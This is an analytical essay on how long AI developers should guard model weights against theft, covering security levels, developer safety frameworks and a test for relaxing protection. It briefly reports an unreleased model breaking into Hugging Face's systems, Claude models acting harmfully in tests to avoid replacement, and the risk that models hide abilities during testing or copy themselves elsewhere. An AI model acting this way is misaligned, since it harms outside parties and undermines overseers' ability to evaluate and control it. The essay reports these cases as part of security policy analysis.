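Outside estimates suggest that AI developers' security has improved slightly since 2024, while open-weight models have drawn closer to the frontier, at least in hacking. Ladish in 2024 and Thiergart in 2025 both put most leading developers around SL2 to SL3, though Thiergart thought some were much lower and said weights were sometimes still on researchers' own laptops. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3, close to what the Financial Times' sources said.

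These are all personal judgements rather than audits, and they differ so little that the apparent improvement could be a difference of opinion. They do make a large fall in security seem unlikely.

In October 2024, Anthropic listed security controls that it planned or already had, including fake weights to lure intruders and a rule that access to the real weights be temporary and approved by a second employee (Anthropic 2026). *Closing the AI Security Gap* credits the company with two later steps towards SL4. Anthropic allows only approved software to run on its machines, and it limits how fast data can leave. SL4 requires that limit to be enforced in hardware, but Anthropic enforces it in the network. By April 2026 the company had also started research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers in the world.

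Anthropic made some basic mistakes in the same period. In March 2026 a badly configured publishing system revealed information about Claude Mythos Preview before the company had announced the model, and the source code of Claude Code leaked later that month. In April, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, unauthorised users reportedly reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day Project Glasswing launched. Reaching a model isn't the same as copying its weights. But if rapid depreciation were making Anthropic careless, we would expect lapses with models that were nearly worthless, and the April incident involved its newest and most capable model.

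OpenAI tightened its security in August 2026 because of what its models could do. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports two triggers. An upcoming system called Astra might have reached the company's critical threshold for hacking ability, and another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI restricted network access and permissions across its research systems and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). The main aim was to keep models from getting out, but restricting access also makes weights harder to steal.

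There is one documented case of a developer narrowing its protection of weights. Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard protects models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The original version was meant to stop theft by any insider except those working for a highly sophisticated state. In May 2025, Anthropic extended the exception to all sophisticated insiders, so it no longer promised to stop a skilled employee from stealing the model.

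Anthropic reasoned that the weapons threat comes from many people using a model without safeguards. It thought a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its restrictions, was more likely to lead to this than theft. It added that so few employees could steal a model that they made little difference to the risk. A less charitable explanation is that Anthropic couldn't guard against insiders in time, since it first applied the standard to a model the following week. Neither explanation depends on how long the model would sell.

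Muffett openly argues for less effort on protecting weights, but he writes as a security engineer, not on behalf of a developer. Anthropic's changelog gives reasons for most revisions of its policy since 2023 and doesn't mention short model life or falling prices. That omission is only weak evidence that these factors played no part, since a company would be unlikely to tell its customers that it was guarding a model less because the model would soon be worthless. Still, the link between short product life and low spending is an inference from incentives, which no one who sets a security budget has confirmed.

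### Where rivals enter the rules

Developers openly allow for rivals' behaviour in their safety frameworks, the policies that set out how they will handle severe risks. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, says that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

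The clause appears to cover the security of weights, because the framework elsewhere defines safeguards as "safety and security controls". If so, the last condition is very weak when the rival has published its weights, since published weights have no protection against theft and any security control would be more protective. The main limit is then OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk.

The AI safety campaigner Max Tegmark told Fortune (2025) that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". However, the requirement to announce any adjustment should at least make each one visible. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, so it may change or remove the clause.

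Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a similar provision in a footnote, reproduced in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. If a rival passed a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards, including security, because its model would add little to the risk. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity stresses that the company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

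The July 2026 version only recommends that the whole industry adopt "security roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace scarce weapons experts. In its own plan for such models, Anthropic promises only protections at least as strong as the existing ASL-3 ones. The difference applies directly to weights, since the recommendation is meant to prevent theft, among other dangers.

In an appendix, Anthropic makes some of its commitments depend on the size of its lead. It promises to delay development as long as necessary to contain catastrophic risk if it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research and it is clear that no competitor will soon have one. The promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If competitors have strong protections, Anthropic promises to match or exceed them. A short lead therefore weakens what Anthropic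 promises about security, which is the closest either company's rules come to the argument that a short commercial life weakens the incentive to protect weights.

But both companies' clauses depend on what rivals release and how well they protect it, and neither mentions lost revenue. OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's old footnote are based on marginal risk, while Anthropic's current policy is based on the fear that a careful company would fall behind careless ones.

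If a competitor releases a better closed model with excellent safeguards, OpenAI's older model loses most of its customers, but the clause gives OpenAI no reason to relax its protections. If a competitor instead publishes a model that is equally dangerous but unpleasant to use, OpenAI keeps its customers and the clause may apply.

### Telling the explanations apart

Short commercial life is one of several possible reasons for weak protection, and they predict different things.

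| Main reason for weak protection | What we should observe |
|---|---|
| Short commercial life | A developer relaxes protection of a model when a better closed model takes its customers |
| Low marginal risk | It relaxes when an open-weight model matches the dangerous abilities, even if customers stay |
| Cost | Protection improves when security gets cheaper or the developer gets richer |
| Slower research | Protection is much stronger wherever researchers don't need access |
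| Harm that falls on others | Protection improves when laws or contracts make the developer pay for that harm |

A shortage of money alone doesn't explain the current level of security well. Anthropic's revenue has grown enormously since May 2025, while outside estimates of its security have moved by perhaps half a level. Some of the money may have gone into protection that isn't finished yet. SL5 would still be a huge expense for any company, but approved-software lists and second signatures would not.

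There is better support for the explanation that companies limit protection because it slows research. Thiergart thinks AI companies would not accept the strict division of information usual in secret government programmes, because it would reduce productivity too much. Insiders are the hardest group to guard against without obstructing their work, and Anthropic excluded them from the threats its standard covers. OpenAI did accept a delay to its largest planned training run, but only after one of its models had broken into another organisation's systems.

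That incident also fits the explanation about harm to others, since OpenAI acted once the harm had become public and its own reputation was at stake. Legal pressure is growing too. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate framework to show how its security practices meet new rules in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the rules changed those practices or only how OpenAI documents them.

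Developers' treatment of unreleased models is the hardest to explain by short commercial life. If developers matched protection to remaining commercial value, they would guard a model most carefully just before release, as film studios try to do. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that developers' security isn't well matched to their most capable internal models, some of which have no safeguards. It treats OpenAI as an exception because the company accepts that internal models may need extra protection. But even OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires additional safeguards during development only when a model reaches a critical level of danger. Published policies may understate what companies do, but they contain no sign that developers adjust protection to a model's commercial age.

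This is evidence against depreciation affecting how developers protect individual models, but depreciation may still reduce the overall security budget. A developer that keeps all its weights behind the same defences would save almost nothing by moving an old model somewhere less secure, so the old model would stay well protected even if the developer thought it was worthless. But the same developer might have refused to pay for a better data centre because it expected every model in it to be obsolete within a year.

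Someone with inside access could separate some of these explanations. The same weights are often stored both on servers that answer customers and on systems that researchers use. Both copies have the same commercial life, and a thief could do the same harm with either, so if the customer-facing copy is much better guarded, the likely reason is that strict protection there doesn't slow research. An auditor could also compare a developer's security plans before and after a major open-weight release, such as GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and check which planned projects the developer cancelled and what reasons it recorded.

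Studying the overall budget requires a different method. Levin and colleagues got 650 executives to answer partly by asking about their industries instead of their own companies, so nobody had to reveal company secrets. A similar survey could ask security chiefs at AI companies, cloud providers and chip makers how much more they would expect a typical developer to spend on protecting weights if each model stayed competitive for three years instead of six months. The results would be rough because there are only a handful of frontier developers, but they would be the first direct evidence of how product life affects this spending.

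## How long a set of weights needs guarding

Market value is a poor guide to danger, so a developer needs another way to decide when it can stop defending a model against state hackers. The arguments about harm suggest that it can relax once three conditions hold together:

1. Anyone can download a model that is at least as capable, including in dangerous domains such as hacking and biology.
2. Defences against those capabilities are in place.
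3. The old weights reveal nothing useful about the developer's newer models.

This test combines ideas from the works discussed so far but does not appear in this form in any of them. Relaxing protection means reducing it to ordinary security against criminals, not removing it.

Let G be the number of months from release until an open equal appears, D the number until defenders are ready, and R the number until the developer no longer uses anything the weights would give away. The model then needs strong protection for

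max(G, D, R)

months. If G is 6, D is 12 and R is 18, that means a year and a half. A model whose exclusive profit halves every six months would have lost seven eighths of it by then, but profit appears nowhere in the formula.

### Why an open equal isn't enough

Two official rules have used a version of the first condition alone. One is in the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its security commitment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, exempts a model if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download. If a model isn't exempt, its developer must protect the weights until it publishes or securely deletes them. The commitment has no separate check for dangerous domains. If a regulator compared overall ability, many models would become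 exempt within months, since Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the general lag at about four months.

The other rule was an American export control from January 2025. It exempted closed models less powerful than the most advanced open-weight model, according to the law firm Thompson Hine's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing ICs and Certain Closed AI* (2025). *The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, explains that the rule measured a model's power by the number of operations used to train it. The threshold therefore rose whenever someone released an open-weight model trained with more operations than any earlier one. Developers could classify their own models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule.

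Training operations are easy to count but are a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. Because training methods keep improving, a new closed model could take less computing power to train than last year's largest open model and still be much more capable.

Defences are required as well as an equivalent open model because either one could be imperfect. If either were perfect, it would make a theft harmless on its own, but nobody can confirm that it is, and nobody can recall a stolen model.

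Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer is 90 percent sure that an open model matches its own. If it is wrong, a theft would do $1 billion of harm to outsiders. Relaxing protection would raise the yearly chance of theft from 2 percent to 20 percent. The expected extra harm is

10 percent × 18 percent × $1 billion = $18 million a year

so continued protection is worth up to that much. If defences would prevent nine tenths of the harm, it is worth only $1.8 million. A developer that could be certain about the open equal could ignore the state of the defences, but the tests that show a match are rarely that reliable. Defences also tend to arrive late. Nevo points out that attackers can use a new AI tool at once, while defenders often have to evaluate it, get approval and coordinate with others before they install it on critical systems.

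The last condition is that the old weights would tell a thief nothing useful about the developer's current products. A finished version can be obsolete while newer ones are still built on the same pretrained base. A thief could study the old weights to learn about the design, or practise on them to find ways around the safeguards of a related model. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) gives research as one reason to keep old models, and argues that there is still a lot to learn from them, especially by comparing them with modern ones. A rival with a stolen copy could make some of the same comparisons. The condition is hard to meet, and a weakness of the test is that only the developer knows enough to judge whether it has been met.

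### Three cases

| | Open equal, including in dangerous domains | Defences in place | Reveals nothing about newer models | Current sales | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased frontier model | No | No | No | None | Guard as strongly as possible |
| Retired general model that open models have matched | Probably | Mostly, for hacking | Depends on the base | Almost none | Relax after checking |
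| Old specialised model with hazardous knowledge | No | No | Probably | None | Keep guarding, or delete |

An unreleased frontier model fails every part of the test. It would look worthless judged by its current sales but not by its owner's expected profit, so a forward-looking owner would reach the same conclusion as the test. The people who most need to prepare may not know the model exists. Covino and Delaney warned in The Cipher Brief that Chinese hackers who target internal models could come to know more about American AI than American security officials do.

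Claude Opus 3 is an example of a retired general model. Anthropic released it in March 2024. By that July, Meta had published Llama 3.1 405B, which was level with a newer and better Claude model. The open models of late 2026 are unlikely to be worse than Opus 3 at hacking, and defenders have had more than two years to fix the kinds of flaws it could find. Biology needs a separate check, because developers of open models may have filtered dangerous material out of their training data. Only Anthropic knows whether it still uses anything that the weights would reveal. If it doesn't, the test would probably allow it to relax its protection of them.

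An AI company might not save much by relaxing its protection of a retired model's weights. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company retired the model on January 5, 2026 but still offers it to all paid subscribers, and to software developers on request. The weights must therefore still be on working servers, presumably behind defences that newer models need anyway.

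Suppose the specialised model is a small one that a company trained on unpublished laboratory data about viruses to help design vaccines. A few years later a general model does the job better, and every customer leaves. No open model contains the same knowledge, because nobody else had the data, and medical defences against a misused virus may still be years away. The weights have no market value, but under the test the company should keep guarding them.

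This model could easily fall outside official rules. The American export rule covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, far more than a small specialised model would need. The EU's rules on model security apply to general-purpose models, and this one may be too narrow to count. Its smaller file would also make it easier to steal than a frontier model.

Conversely, customers may keep paying for a closed model even though an equally dangerous open one exists. The closed model's owner would still have good reason to guard it, but the public would have little to lose from its theft.

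### Storing, deleting or publishing retired weights

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had released, and of every model it used significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Besides research, its reasons were that some users are attached to particular models, that some Claude models took harmful actions in tests to avoid being replaced, and, more speculatively, that the models might have interests that matter morally.

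Mowshowitz wrote at the time, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies. Other developers may well keep their old weights without promising to, since storage is cheap. *Model weight preservation*, an essay on the ethics of the policy, calls it a good precedent but says preservation probably does less direct good than it seems to.

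The promise means a set of weights may need protection for decades after its last sale. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic had retired eight Claude models in twelve months. At that pace, the archive would hold eighty more after ten years. According to Techzine's *xAI makes Grok 2.5 open source*, Grok 2.5, xAI's main 2024 model, takes up about 500 gigabytes. Eighty models of that size would fit on two large hard drives, although many newer models are bigger.

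Most of the archive should be fairly harmless. A typical general model is retired 16 months after release, when a free model has already matched it for nine to twelve months. The danger comes from the few exceptions, and the chance of theft grows the longer they are kept. If a thief has a 2 percent chance each year of getting into the archive, the chance is 6 percent over three years but 33 percent over twenty. A developer should therefore review each archived model regularly and move any that fail the test somewhere safer.

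Offline storage is the obvious choice for weights that nobody uses from day to day. It puts them out of reach of most remote attacks, so physical theft and dishonest staff make up a larger share of the remaining risk. Limits on how fast data can leave a network don't stop someone from walking out with a drive. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends encrypting stored weights, partly in hardware, and keeping them on secure servers instead of local devices. A thief who takes an encrypted drive also needs the key, which the developer can store elsewhere and split among several people.

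Deletion is safer still, if it reaches every copy. Nevo's list of attack routes includes extra, less secure copies of sensitive data, and a forgotten backup is one such copy. If every copy is encrypted, the developer can make them all useless at once by destroying the only key. *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, guidance from government security agencies, advises organisations to plan for the irretrievable deletion of both models and keys. The UK government's voluntary code on AI security now has a principle on the end of a system's life, including the decommissioning of models.

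In *On model weight preservation*, Haggstrom thinks that Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights could prevent deletion when it matters most. Developers have often discovered new abilities in a model months after releasing it, and a capable model might hide some during testing. If Anthropic found out late that a released model was extremely dangerous in biology or hacking, keeping the weights could be "unacceptably reckless", because someone might steal them or the model might copy itself elsewhere. In the online discussion, a reader suggested treating such weights like the remaining smallpox samples, encrypted and isolated, so that researchers could still study what went wrong. Haggstrom agreed that this might sometimes be right, but didn't want an earlier promise to distort the decision.

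This objection seems correct. Anthropic's published commitment contains no exception for a model that turns out to be too dangerous to keep. Adding one would easily answer the objection and would apply to few models, though it would weaken the reassurance that the commitment is meant to give to models.

Publishing the weights removes any need to keep them secret. xAI has done this with older models. The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* reports that the company published Grok 2's weights in August 2025, under a licence that forbids using the model to train other large models. Musk said Grok 3 would follow in about six months, and he repeated the pledge in February 2026, according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026). OpenAI has been less definite. Futurism's *For Altman's Eyes Only* reports that when a Reddit user asked whether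 OpenAI would publish models that were no longer state of the art, its product chief, Kevin Weil, replied that the company would think about doing more of this.

According to TechBriefly, xAI publishes each generation of its models once the next is stable. That timetable follows the product cycle, but a model's dangerous abilities don't disappear when its successor is ready. Grok 2.5 was probably safe to publish by August 2025, because stronger open models already existed. A future model with an unusual ability in biology might be unsafe to publish however old it was. Publishing weights should require clearer evidence of safety than relaxing security, because relaxing security only makes theft more likely, while publishing gives the weights to everyone.

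### Paying for protection the owner doesn't need

An owner has little commercial reason to guard the specialised virus model. One remedy is a rule that ties a model's protection to its capability, so that protection doesn't fall when revenue does.

Anthropic recommends that the industry take precautions against opportunistic theft of models that could help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons. It recommends SL4 for models that could replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research. Anthropic suggests judging whether a model replaces an expert by comparison with a world that has only the best AI of 2023. On that baseline, a model doesn't drop below the threshold just because an equally capable open model is released. This keeps developers from using each new release to justify the next, but it also means that the threshold itself provides no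 point at which they can stop guarding a model's weights.

How strong the security must be also depends on who might attack. Anthropic would base this on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime, so companies inside the regime wouldn't have to treat one another as threats. An enforceable agreement could therefore make security cheaper and more common, but for now the recommendations are voluntary.

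Sharing the cost of research is easier to agree on. Suppose a new security tool costs $100 million to develop and would save each of five developers $40 million. None of them would pay for it alone, but it would save them $200 million in total. Brundage compares this to countries with advanced nuclear security helping others lock up their stockpiles. He wants public money for free, well-documented software that lets employees use a model without being able to copy it, and for chips that keep weights encrypted even while running a model. He says these chips don't yet work at the necessary scale.

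Nevo proposes a larger government programme in which American intelligence agencies would share their methods for checking software and would test the defences of important AI systems by attacking them every quarter. Some of this cooperation has begun. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a non-profit project in which more than 50 participants from AI companies, data centres, chip makers and government are working on a common plan for SL5.

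Brundage would use the strictest measures only for a few models. He imagines a "security vs. convenience" knob that a company turns up for its most sensitive weights, while most people still use ordinary models without extra trouble. Similarly, the EU's drafters say in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's site that they wrote the Code's safety and security chapter for only about 5 to 15 providers.

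The main objection is that strictly guarding even a few models could take too much money and research time. Brundage concedes that extreme measures could destroy the lead they are supposed to protect. Public funding can pay for tools, but it can't give back lost research time. Protection matters most for unreleased models, but researchers need constant access to those and hardly any to retired ones, so locking up the newest weights slows research far more than locking up the archive. The test can't remove that conflict and can only save a company the expense and frustration of strictly guarding old models that no longer need it.

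Misjudged capability is harder to deal with. A developer that underestimates a model will guard it too lightly from the start. New techniques can also make old weights more capable than they were at release. These gains matter less for the comparison with open models, because a technique that improves an old closed model will often improve an equally capable open one too. They matter more for defences, which may have been adequate only against the model's earlier abilities. A developer should therefore retest an old model with current methods before relaxing its protection, and keep a safety margin for abilities that the tests miss.
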